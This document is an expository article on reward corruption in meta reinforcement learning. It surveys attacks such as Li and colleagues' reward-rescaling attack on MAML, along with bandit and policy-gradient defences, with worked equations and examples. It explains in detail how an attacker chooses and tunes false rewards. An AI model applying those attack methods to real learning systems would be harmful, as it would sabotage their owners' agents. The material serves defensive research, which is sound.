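# Minimax adversarial training as a defence of meta reinforcement learning against reward corruption

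## Meta reinforcement learning, false rewards and worst-case training

Meta reinforcement learning (meta RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little experience. The agent adapts using rewards, numbers that score what it has just done. Anyone who can falsify those numbers can therefore spoil the adaptation without altering the agent itself. Researchers call this reward corruption, or reward poisoning. The agent observes false rewards, while its true rewards, which measure how well it is really doing, stay the same.

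One proposed defence is minimax adversarial training, in which the agent trains against an attacker that learns to do as much damage as a fixed limit allows. Two papers provide the direct evidence on whether this works in meta RL. Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated navigation and running tasks, mostly from the attacker's side. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, against attackers that learned alongside it.

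### Tasks, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A task determines which states can follow which actions and what reward each action brings. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and is now usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final step. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less, and J(θ) is the policy's average return.

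The simplest task is the multi-armed bandit, which has no changing state. On each pull, the agent chooses one of k arms and receives a random reward centred on that arm's unknown average. It tries to collect as much reward as it can in a fixed number of pulls. The agent can learn about the arms only from these rewards, which makes bandits a natural test bed for false rewards.

Many RL methods improve the policy by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J(θ) fastest:

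$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\, R^h\right]$$

Here H is the number of steps in the episode, and R^h is the sum of the rewards from step h to the end. The logarithm's gradient points towards weights that make action a_h more likely, and R^h scales that gradient. In practice the agent estimates the whole expression from a batch of episodes. Reversing the sign of every reward in the batch reverses the update, but adding the same constant to every reward leaves the update unchanged on average if the episodes have a fixed length. False rewards therefore do damage by changing which actions look better than others.

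*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes meta RL as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts to one task, while the outer loop uses many tasks drawn from a distribution p to improve how the inner loop adapts. For example, a robot cook trained in many kitchens needs only a brief look around a customer's kitchen to find the pots. According to the survey, this training requires a great deal of data, and the learned procedure may fail on tasks unlike the ones it was trained on.

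### Gradient-based and in-context adaptation

There are two kinds of meta RL that matter here, and they differ in what changes when the agent meets a new task. In gradient-based meta RL the weights change. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard method, MAML, which trains a starting policy from which one or a few gradient steps go a long way. This starting policy, with parameters θ, is the meta policy. Each round of training goes as follows:

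1. Draw a batch of tasks from p.
2. In each task i, run the meta policy for a few episodes and record a first batch of data, D¹.
3. Take a gradient step on that data: θᵢ′ = θ + α∇̂Jᵢ(θ, D¹), where α is the step size and the hat marks an estimate.
4. Run the adapted policy θᵢ′ in the same task and record a second batch, D².
5. Use the second batches to move θ in the direction that raises the returns of the adapted policies.

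Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, steps 4 and 5 complete the outer one. Written as one objective, the method looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p}\, \mathbb{E}_{D^1}\left[ J_i\big(\theta + \alpha \hat\nabla J_i(\theta, D^1)\big) \right]$$

The meta policy is scored only after the adaptation step. It can perform at a mediocre level before adaptation and still score very well, provided that a little experience turns it into a good policy for the task.

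In in-context reinforcement learning, the weights of the agent's network stay fixed, and the agent makes better choices as the network takes in a longer history of its actions and rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to 2016 and reports the common hypothesis that the network has learned to carry out some RL algorithm, known or unknown, each time it computes an action.

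RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is one of the founding systems of meta reinforcement learning. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal "hidden" state from step to step. At every step the network receives the current state, the previous action, the previous reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. The hidden state persists across episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights slowly, over many tasks, to raise the total reward across all the episodes in a task. Within a task, the hidden state is the only part of the network that changes, so quick learning has to happen there.

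The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), the starting point for Sasnauskas and colleagues, achieves a similar result by supervised learning. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, sample a task, a set of past interactions in it (states, actions, rewards, next states) and a query state, and train the network to predict the best action in that state. In a new task, the network starts with an empty history, samples actions from its predictions, and adds the results to the history. Its predictions are spread out at first, so it tries different actions, and they narrow later. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this amounts to posterior sampling, an established RL method that draws a guess about the task from its current beliefs and acts on that guess. Those beliefs come from training on uncorrupted rewards,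 which leaves DPT vulnerable to corrupted ones.

### Where a false reward does harm

A meta-RL agent has to observe rewards after training because, as Beck and colleagues point out, the reward function is part of what it does not know about a new task. Hiding the rewards to protect the agent from corruption would therefore prevent it from finding out what the task is.

| Method | Role of rewards in meta-training | Role of rewards in a new task |
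|---|---|---|
| MAML | Weights in both the inner and the outer gradient | Weights in the adaptation step |
| RL² | Inputs to the network, and the quantity that training maximises | Inputs to the network |
| DPT | Inputs to the network; the training target is the best action | Inputs to the network |

DPT's middle cell is a partial shelter. False rewards in its training data make the inputs misleading, but the network still learns from correct answers. (This assumes that someone knows the best actions. Lee and colleagues suggest that, where nobody does, a slower RL algorithm can find them, and false rewards could then corrupt the answers too.)

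The two columns correspond to two kinds of attack. Training-time corruption means false rewards during meta-training, which produce a bad meta policy or bad weights. Test-time corruption means false rewards while the finished agent adapts to a new task. Most earlier work on reward poisoning concerns training-time attacks on ordinary RL. For instance, *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) showed that corrupting rewards at only a small fraction of the training steps made several standard algorithms learn poor policies.

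Corrupted rewards can harm an ordinary agent only during training. As Sasnauskas and colleagues explain, a fixed policy that depends only on the current state behaves the same whatever its rewards are. For example, a walking robot with frozen weights and no input for rewards keeps walking if someone replaces all its rewards with zeros. An in-context agent also has frozen weights, but it computes its next action from an input that includes its rewards, so changing the rewards changes the action. The attacker targets the learning procedure that the frozen weights carry out. A MAML agent has the same weakness during its adaptation step, but becomes an ordinary fixed policy again if it then stops updating.

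Li and colleagues study corruption during training and test the resulting meta policies without any attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues study corruption at test time. They claim to be, to their knowledge, the first to study reward poisoning in meta RL. That claim is too broad given the 2022 paper, but it is easier to accept if limited to in-context agents attacked at test time.

### Noise, false observations and real changes

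Random noise can make rewards misleading even without an attacker, but it averages out over many pulls. Suppose that arm A of a bandit pays 0.8 on average and arm B pays 0.5, with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 (the noise level in Lee and colleagues' bandits). After 100 pulls of each arm, the uncertainty in each average is about 0.03, so the better arm is clear. If an attacker subtracts 1 from arm A's reward on 40 per cent of the pulls, however, the average the agent observes for A falls to 0.4, below B's, and further pulls only make the wrong answer look more certain.

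An attacker can instead falsify the agent's observations of its state, for example by altering camera images. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists several such attacks. A fixed policy has no protection against them, because it still uses its observations.

A real change of task is the hardest case to tell apart from corruption. If arm A's rewards suddenly drop, the arm may truly have become worse, in which case the old rewards were accurate but are out of date, and the agent should forget them and switch. But if an attacker is only making the arm look worse, the old rewards are still good evidence and the agent should keep using them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys in-context agents whose environment changes while they are acting in it, and lists both context poisoning and stale evidence among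 the field's open problems.

### Budgets and ε-contamination

No learner can withstand an attacker who can change everything, so every formal treatment limits what the attacker can change. Li and colleagues distinguish limits on volume (how much of the data the attacker may alter) from limits on magnitude (how far it may move each reward). Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, used a magnitude limit for ordinary RL. Their attacker changes a reward r to r + δ, where |δ| may not exceed a cap. They proved that the attack cannot succeed if the cap is below one threshold, and that it can succeed if the cap is above a second, higher threshold.

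A convenient way to limit volume is ε-contamination, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. In the form that Sasnauskas and colleagues use, the reward that the agent observes at step h is

$$\tilde r_h = \begin{cases} r_h^{\dagger} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \\ \bar r_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where r̄ is the true reward and r† is the attacker's substitute. The agent sees only the result and has no marker for which rewards are false. Their attacker also has a magnitude budget B, and it is a soft one: the attacker may exceed B but pays a penalty in its own objective. For a bandit, B applies to the changes on all the arms together, measured as the length of a vector. With five arms and B = 3, the attacker can shift one arm by 3, or all five by about 1.3 each.

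The attacker's effect depends on both limits. If an agent averages its rewards, a lie of size d told with probability ε moves the average by εd. The attacker therefore needs εd above 0.3 to hide the gap of 0.3 between arms A and B by lowering A alone, which at ε = 0.1 means lies larger than 3. A defence that holds at one combination of ε and the size limit B may fail at another, so a robustness result that omits either number is not very informative.

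Attackers also differ in what they can react to. A non-adaptive attacker follows a fixed rule, such as "always subtract 1 from arm A", while an adaptive attacker chooses false rewards based on what the agent has done so far. Zhang and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, adaptive attacks on ordinary RL reach their goal in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas non-adaptive attacks need exponentially many.

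### The worst case and the order of play

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs from an attacker that is updated to harm that model. It first became prominent with image classifiers, where the attacker alters pictures slightly to cause mistakes. Pinto and colleagues brought it to RL in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) by training a protagonist agent together with a second agent that applied destabilising forces to it.

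For reward corruption the defender's aim has a compact form. Let V(θ, δ) be the average true return of an agent with parameters θ when an attacker uses attack δ, and let Δ be the set of attacks within the budget. The defender wants

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; V(\theta, \delta)$$

The attack changes what the agent observes, but V is calculated from the true rewards. The attacker can therefore lower V only by making the agent choose worse actions.

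Reading the formula from the left, the learner commits first and the attacker replies with whatever hurts most. This is the maximin problem. If the attacker commits first and the learner replies, the two operators change places and the problem is minimax. "Minimax training" serves as a loose name for both, which is unfortunate, because the order can change the answer. Take a learner with two possible rules and an attacker with two possible attacks, and let the entries be true returns (the numbers are invented):

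| | Attacker lowers the best arm's rewards | Attacker raises the worst arm's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learner discounts unusually low rewards | 8 | 2 |
| Learner discounts unusually high rewards | 4 | 6 |

If the learner commits first, the attacker answers the upper rule with the second attack, for a return of 2, and the lower rule with the first attack, for a return of 4. The learner therefore picks the lower rule, and the maximin value is 4. If the attacker commits first, the learner can get 8 against the first attack and 6 against the second. The attacker therefore picks the second, and the minimax value is 6. The learner gains 2 points by going second because it already knows which attack it faces.

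Going second can never hurt. For any θ and any δ,

$$\min_{\delta'} V(\theta, \delta') \;\le\; V(\theta, \delta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta'} V(\theta', \delta)$$

The left side does not depend on δ and the right side does not depend on θ. The inequality therefore still holds when the learner maximises the left side over θ and the attacker minimises the right side over δ, so maximin never exceeds minimax.

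The two are sometimes equal. If the 6 in the table were a 3, a learner that commits first would get 3 from the lower rule, and an attacker that commits first could hold the learner to 3 with the second attack. That entry would be a saddle point, the smallest number in its row and the largest in its column. The strategies that produce it would also form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. The original table has no saddle point, but it has an equilibrium if both sides may randomise. The learner uses its upper rule a quarter of the time, the attacker uses each attack half the time, and the average return is 5 whichever side commits first.

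In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Li and colleagues make the attacker the leader, since they ask how to corrupt a learner that will then train as well as it can on whatever rewards it receives. A deployed agent with frozen weights is the leader instead, because it has committed to its policy and anyone can study it and choose an attack to suit. The relevant guarantee for such an agent is its maximin value. Sasnauskas and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium and say that their training procedure approximates it.

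None of this is guaranteed when neural networks replace the small table. Li and colleagues note that the min and the max in their problem cannot in general be swapped, because the objective is nonconvex in one side's parameters and nonconcave in the other's. This objective has many separate hills and valleys, and a gradient method may stop at any of them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) similarly describes the equilibrium in Pinto and colleagues' method as typically difficult to find. An agent trained against a learning attacker has faced only the attacks that attacker found, and the worst attack in Δ may be a different one.

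Experiments with bandits usually report cumulative regret instead of return. It is the true reward that the agent has lost, over all its pulls so far, compared with always taking the best arm:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{k} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_k}\right)$$

where μ is an arm's true average, a* is the best arm and a_k is the arm that the agent chose at pull k. Lower is better. An agent that an attacker has talked into pulling arm B (0.5) instead of arm A (0.8) a hundred times has a regret of 30, whatever rewards it saw. For a sense of scale in a clean environment, one with no false rewards, Duan and colleagues' five-armed bandits paid 1 or 0, with each arm's chance of paying drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The best of five such arms would earn about 417 over 500 pulls on average. RL² earned 401.6 and random choice 249.8, which puts their regrets at roughly 15 and 167.

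## Defences for an agent that learns a single task

Most defences against false rewards protect an agent that learns one task without experience of related tasks. Some infer from the false rewards what the true ones could have been. Others estimate each action's average reward with methods that limit false rewards to a small effect on the estimate. Unlike adversarial training, these defences need no practice against a simulated attacker, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about the real one.

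### Reasoning back from the attacker's goal

Banihashem, Singla and Radanović (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who wants the agent to adopt one particular policy, the target policy π†. Before the agent learns anything, the attacker replaces the whole reward function, which holds one number for each pair of state and action. This attacker knows the task completely and has no budget, but it is economical. Among all the reward functions under which π† beats every other deterministic policy by at least a margin m, it picks the one closest to the truth:

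$$\hat R = \arg\min_{R} \|R - \bar R\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \rho^{\pi_\dagger}(R) \ge \rho^{\pi}(R) + m \;\text{ for every other deterministic } \pi$$

Here R̄ is the true reward function, R̂ is the poisoned one, and ρ^π(R) is the score of policy π under R (its average discounted return times a constant). An agent with no defence learns the best policy under R̂, which is π†.

The defended agent knows R̂ and how this kind of attacker works. It considers every true reward function that the attacker would have turned into R̂, and maximises its score under the worst of them:

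$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{R}\; \rho^{\pi}(R) \quad \text{such that the attack turns } R \text{ into } \hat R$$

This is a maximin problem, although the minimum runs over possible truths instead of possible attacks.

A bandit with invented numbers shows how the defence works. Arms A, B and C have true average rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker wants B to appear better than each other arm by at least m = 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A to 0.6 and raises B to 0.7. C stays the same because B already beats it by enough. The agent now sees B leading A by exactly 0.1 and C by 0.5. Because the attacker makes the smallest change it can, a lead of exactly m suggests tampering, and a larger lead rules it out for that comparison. The true averages must therefore be 0.6 + x for A, 0.7 − x for B and 0.2 for C, where x is unknown but not negative. Pulling only B guarantees no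 minimum reward, since x has no upper limit. Pulling only A guarantees an average of 0.6. Pulling A and B half the time each gives an average of 0.65 whatever x is, which is the best possible guarantee. Without the defence, the agent would pull only B and average 0.5.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that this reasoning also holds for tasks with many states, provided that every policy visits every state. The agent can find the defence policy efficiently by linear programming, and that policy's true score is never below its score under the poisoned rewards. This guarantee is useful because the agent can calculate the poisoned score.

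They also bound how much the agent still loses compared with the best policy. Let L be that loss for π†, L_D the loss for the defence policy, and g the amount by which the defence policy looks worse than π† under R̂. Where actions do not affect later states, as in a bandit,

$$L_D \le \max\left\{\, g,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(L + m) + (g - m) \right\}$$

In the example, L = 0.3 and g = 0.05, so the bound is 0.15, which is exactly what the defended agent loses. The factor of one half rises towards 1 as actions have more influence on later states. Beyond a certain point the bound can fail, and the defence policy may then be arbitrarily worse than π†.

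In simulations on small tasks the defence recovered part of the loss. On a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34, the defence policy 0.03 and the target policy −0.42. (The paper's caption attaches the last figure to the poisoned rewards, but only the true rewards fit its claim that the defence is an improvement.)

The defence depends heavily on the margin m. If the agent does not know m, it has to guess an upper limit. If the guess is too low, the defence returns π† itself and is useless. A guess that is too high does no harm if an attack took place, but can lower the agent's reward if none did. For instance, if 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 were the true averages in the example, the agent would still split its pulls between A and B, and would earn 0.05 less per pull than if it always pulled B.

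Noise is also a problem, because the agent has to recognise leads of exactly m. In the simulations, random noise added after the attack hid some of these leads and lowered the defence's score. A looser test for equality helped when there was noise but could hurt when there was none. A meta-RL agent that adapts from a few noisy rewards has only a rough estimate of R̂, so it would have trouble using this defence. An attacker who only wants low returns, as in the experiments of Sasnauskas and colleagues, also has no reason to leave such exact leads.

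### Trimming away false rewards

An agent can limit how far false rewards move its estimates without knowing anything about the attacker's aim. The upper confidence bound method (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm, scores each arm by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often, then pulls the arm with the highest score. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, replace the ordinary average with a robust one and call the result crUCB. One of their robust averages is the trimmed mean, which drops the smallest fraction α and the largest fraction α of an arm's rewards and averages the rest.

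Suppose that ten pulls of arm A truly pay 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, an average of 0.8. An attacker subtracts 3 from one 0.7 and one 0.9. Sorted, the rewards that the agent sees are

$$-2.3,\; -2.1,\; 0.5,\; 0.6,\; 0.7,\; 0.8,\; 0.8,\; 0.9,\; 1.0,\; 1.1$$

The ordinary average is 0.2, which puts arm A well below an arm B that pays 0.5. With α = 0.2, the trimmed mean drops the two lowest and the two highest rewards:

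$$\frac{0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9}{6} \approx 0.72$$

Arm A ranks first again, and subtracting 300 instead of 3 would have given the same answer. The estimate is still 0.08 too low because trimming the highest rewards removed two genuine ones.

The method fails if there is a third false reward. If the attacker also subtracts 3 from a reward of 0.8, trimming leaves one false reward in and the estimate falls to 0.23. So α must be at least as large as the fraction of false rewards. Niss and Tewari assume that this holds for every arm at every moment, but it often does not under the random ε-contamination that Sasnauskas and colleagues use. With ε = 0.2, ten pulls contain three or more false rewards about a third of the time.

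If the assumption does hold, the attacker may know everything, including future rewards, and may tell lies of any size. The learner needs to know α and an upper limit σ₀ on the noise. Niss and Tewari then prove that the regret over T pulls of K arms is at most

$$8\sigma_0\sqrt{KT\log T} + 15\sum_a \Delta_a \qquad \text{if} \qquad \alpha \le \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{4\left(\Delta_{\min} + 4\sigma_0\sqrt{6\log T}\right)}$$

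where Δ_a is the gap between arm a and the best arm, and Δ_min is the smallest such gap. This is the same order of growth as for ordinary UCB with no attacker at all. The condition on α is very strict, however. With a gap of 0.3, noise of 0.3 and 500 pulls, it allows slightly less than 1 per cent of the rewards to be false.

Niss and Tewari also give a weaker bound for any α below 1/4, in which part of the regret grows in proportion to T at a rate that depends on α/(1 − 4α). This ratio is about 0.06 at α = 0.05 and reaches 1 at α = 0.2. Neither bound covers ε = 0.4, the level Sasnauskas and colleagues use in their main tests.

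The method does better in practice than these conditions suggest. In simulations with five arms and 1,000 pulls, false rewards at rates of 5 and 10 per cent affected crUCB only slightly. But every algorithm in the comparison did badly when the attacker placed all the false rewards at the start. This matters for meta-RL because it depends on the first few rewards.

### Allowing for the total corruption

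Thompson sampling is posterior sampling for bandits. It draws a value for each arm from that arm's posterior distribution and pulls the arm with the highest value. In *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) protect it against an attacker who can change the rewards, as long as the sizes of the changes in an episode add up to at most C. The attacker sees which arm the agent has pulled before choosing each change.

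If such an attacker used its whole budget to make one arm look bad, it would lower that arm's total observed reward by C. Robust Thompson sampling therefore raises the centre of its belief about each arm by C̄/(k + 1), where k is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm and C̄ is the limit on C that the learner assumes. Apart from noise, the best arm then never looks worse than it is, so the agent keeps trying it. A bad arm that looks good loses most of this increase after enough pulls.

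If C̄ exceeds C, the average regret with N arms is

$$O\left(\sqrt{NT\ln N} + N\bar C + N\right)$$

where O(·) hides constant factors. The loss grows linearly with the corruption, which is close to the best that any method can achieve. For a learner that does not know C, Xu and colleagues suggest C̄ = √(T ln N / N). This protects against corruption up to that amount and promises nothing useful beyond it.

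The hidden constants are enormous, and one step of the proof contains a factor of more than 10²⁹. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and use simulations to show that the method works in practice. With five arms, 5,000 pulls and C = 25, their method soon settled on the best arm, while ordinary Thompson sampling and UCB rarely chose it.

Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, apply a similar idea to bandits in which each arm comes with d numerical features and its average reward is a linear function of them. A pull of one arm is then informative about the others. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, fits the linear function by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Ding and colleagues enlarge the bonus in proportion to C′, an upper limit on the total corruption that the learner must know. Sasnauskas and colleagues call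 this version CRLinUCB. With high probability, its regret is at most

$$\tilde O\left(d\sqrt T\right) + \tilde O\left(d\,(C + C')\sqrt T\right)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are hidden too. Each unit of corruption costs more in a longer episode, because it multiplies √T. Xu and colleagues improve on this for the same type of bandit with a bound of Õ(d√(dT) + d√d·C), in which corruption is a separate term. They do it by giving less weight to the observations with the most influence on the regression.

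Ding and colleagues also offer a method for a learner that does not know C. A second bandit algorithm chooses among the candidate limits 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and learns which works best. With this method, regret grows with T^{3/4} instead of √T.

### Tasks with changing states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, move beyond bandits to tasks with changing states. They modify the natural policy gradient (NPG), which measures each step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. Their attacker is adaptive and may rewrite both rewards and transitions in a fixed fraction of the episodes. They prove that the modified method is robust if the agent's expected future reward is a linear function of known features.

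They also prove that no algorithm can reliably get closer to the best policy than an amount proportional to the fraction of corrupted episodes, even with infinite data. More recently, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studied when an attacker can poison rewards in linear MDPs (tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features).

Sasnauskas and colleagues use ordinary NPG as a baseline in their navigation tests. They cite the 2021 paper's finding that NPG already tolerates contamination if the false rewards are bounded.

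### Why the published settings needed tuning

For their bandit tests, Sasnauskas and colleagues ran crUCB, robust Thompson sampling and CRLinUCB as published, then tuned all three because they did badly. The effect of tuning is clearest in a clean environment, where a good defence should add little regret. The table gives the regret over 500 pulls with the settings for ε = 0.1. CRLinUCB ran on linear bandits, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

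| Method | Published setting | Regret | Tuned setting | Regret | Regret of the ordinary algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Thompson sampling, corruption known | C̄ = total corruption | 84.1 | C̄ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, corruption unknown | C̄ ≈ 12.7 | 49.3 | C̄ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| crUCB | Original bonus | 79.3 | Changed bonus | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| CRLinUCB | C′ = εB × 500 | 110.9 | C′ = εB | 2.9 | 3.5 |

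Robust Thompson sampling fails because it spends nearly the whole episode exploring. At ε = 0.4 and B = 3, the total corruption is about 120, or 0.24 per pull, compared with only 0.005 per pull in the simulation with C = 25. With C̄ = 120, an arm needs about 400 pulls before its bonus falls to 0.3, but the agent has only 500 pulls to share among five arms.

crUCB's problem comes partly from how it trims rewards. The algorithm rounds up the number of rewards it drops at each end, so for an arm with a single pull it drops the only reward. In the implementation that Sasnauskas and colleagues describe, the estimate is then zero while the bonus stays finite, so an arm can get a very low score after one pull. They changed the bonus to depend on the number of rewards left after trimming, which makes it infinite when none are left and forces the agent to try the arm again. The change also makes the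 bonus smaller for arms with many pulls. At α = 0.4, the new formula multiplies the noise term by about 2.2 instead of 5.

CRLinUCB has the same problem as robust Thompson sampling. At ε = 0.4 and B = 3, the recommended C′ is 600, and the resulting bonus outweighs what the agent has learned about the arms. Sasnauskas and colleagues divided C′ by the length of the episode, which gives 1.2, roughly in line with the values Ding and colleagues used in their experiments.

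Tuning greatly lowers these methods' regret in the clean environment, but it removes their guarantees. The theorem for robust Thompson sampling requires C̄ to exceed the total corruption, but the tuned C̄ is 0.5 and the total corruption is 120. CRLinUCB's theorem requires C′ to be at least as large as the corruption. Other methods with good guarantees have similar trouble in short episodes. Niss and Tewari left out BARBAR, a well-known robust bandit algorithm, because it would not have updated its estimates even once in 1,000 pulls and would have chosen arms at random throughout.

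## An attack that rescales rewards during meta-training

Robust averages rely on most of the rewards being true, but the attack that Li and colleagues designed multiplies every reward in a batch by the same number δ. With δ = −1, two arms that give rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 appear to give −0.8 and −0.5, so a trimmed mean ranks them in the wrong order, just as an ordinary mean does.

The attacker targets a MAML agent during meta-training, adjusting δ as the agent learns, and stops when training ends. The meta-policy then adapts to new tasks using true rewards, so any harm must come from the parameters θ learned under attack.

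### Three places to multiply

The agent tries to maximise the MAML objective L(θ), the average return of its adapted policies. Li and colleagues call the collection of the first batch of data, D¹, inner sampling and that of the second, D², outer sampling. The attacker can falsify either batch or both.

| Attack | Falsified rewards | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | D¹ | The adaptation step becomes δ times as long |
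| Outer | D² | The update of the meta policy becomes δ times as long |
| Combined | D¹ and D² | Both |

These effects follow from the policy gradient, which is a sum of terms that each contain the rewards once, as a factor. If every reward in D¹ is δ times its true value, the whole gradient estimate is δ times its true value, and the adapted policy becomes

$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\delta\, \hat\nabla J_i(\theta, D^1)\big) = \theta + (\alpha\delta)\, \hat\nabla J_i(\theta, D^1)$$

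The inner attack is therefore equivalent to changing the inner step size from α to αδ. At δ = 1 the step is unchanged. At δ = 0 the agent does not adapt, and at δ = 3 it takes a step three times the normal length and may overshoot. A negative δ moves it in the wrong direction, towards actions that earned less in the task it has just sampled.

An outer attack with a constant positive δ is fairly harmless in theory, since the meta policy that maximises δL(θ) also maximises L(θ), and δ changes only how fast the agent learns. With a negative δ, meta-training minimises L(θ) instead, so it searches for a starting policy from which adaptation leads to low returns.

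The inner attack is subtler because it leaves the rewards in D² uncorrupted. The agent correctly measures how well its adapted policies do and improves the meta policy in response. But training makes the meta policy a good starting point for a step of length αδ, while the steps taken after training have length α.

### The attacker's problem

Write f(δ, θ) for the average return of the adapted policies under the inner attack:

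$$f(\delta, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p}\, \mathbb{E}_{D^1}\left[ J_i\big(\theta + \delta\alpha \hat\nabla J_i(\theta, D^1)\big) \right]$$

so that f(1, θ) = L(θ). The agent does not know about δ and maximises f. The attacker wants the resulting meta policy to do badly once rewards are true again, which gives a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\max_{\theta} f(\delta, \theta)$$

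Here Δ is the range of multipliers open to the attacker.

The attacker cannot solve this from the data it sees. To estimate L(θ), it needs returns from policies that adapted with the correct step, but because of its own interference, D² comes from policies that adapted with the wrong one. The attacker could compute the correct step itself, but it would then have to run the resulting policies in the tasks, and Li and colleagues want an attack that needs no interaction with the environment beyond the agent's own. The attacker would also have to know how the agent's final meta policy changes with δ, which depends on the whole course of training.

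Li and colleagues therefore replace L with f in the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \max_{\theta}\; f(\delta, \theta)$$

This is a minimax problem in the strict sense, with the attacker committing first. It is much easier for the attacker, since the average true return in D² is an estimate of f. The chain rule gives the direction in which to change δ:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \delta} = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \hat\nabla J_i(\theta, D^1) \cdot \nabla J_i(\theta_i') \right]$$

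The expression is the average dot product of two gradients, one at the meta policy and one at the adapted policy. The agent's data from the two sampling steps are enough to estimate both. If the gradients mostly point the same way, a longer step would help the agent, so the attacker lowers δ. The attacker does not have to predict the agent's reaction, because at a maximum over θ, a small shift in θ leaves f unchanged to first order. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the derivative of the maximum with respect to δ is therefore the derivative above.

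### What Proposition 1 guarantees

The replacement changes the question, because f measures returns during the attack and the attacker cares about returns after it. Li and colleagues connect the two in their Proposition 1, which bounds the later performance of the meta policy that the agent learns:

$$L\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big) \;\le\; f\big(\delta, \theta^*(\delta)\big) + C\,|\delta - 1|$$

for some constant C. The reason is simple. The correct and the falsified adaptation steps start from the same θ and go along the same line, so they end at points whose distance is α|δ − 1| times the length of the gradient estimate. If gradient estimates have bounded length and returns change at a bounded rate as the parameters change, then the two returns cannot differ by more than a multiple of |δ − 1|.

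An attacker that pushes f down thus lowers part of an upper limit on L. Unfortunately for the argument, the other part rises as δ moves away from 1, and it always rises by at least as much. The proof works for every θ and in both directions, so f(δ, θ) + C|δ − 1| is never below L(θ). Taking the maximum over θ on both sides gives

$$\max_\theta f(\delta, \theta) + C\,|\delta - 1| \;\ge\; \max_\theta L(\theta)$$

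The right side is the value of the bound at δ = 1. An attacker who minimised the entire bound would therefore leave the rewards unchanged. The minimax problem leaves out the second term, and Proposition 1 alone gives no reason to expect the minimax solution to do much damage.

A small invented example shows how far f and L can come apart. Let the policy be a single number θ, and let there be two equally common tasks with returns

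$$J_1(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad J_2(\theta) = -\tfrac{5}{2}(\theta + 1)^2$$

The best θ is 1 for the first task and −1 for the second, which has a steeper penalty for deviating from the best value. The step size α is 0.1, and the agent uses exact gradients. For each δ, the table gives the agent's best meta policy under attack, the average return the attacker sees, and the average return once the true rewards are restored.

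| δ | Meta policy θ*(δ) | Return under attack, f | Return after the attack, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| 0 | −0.67 | −0.83 | −0.60 |
| −10 | −0.96 | −3.91 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.25 |

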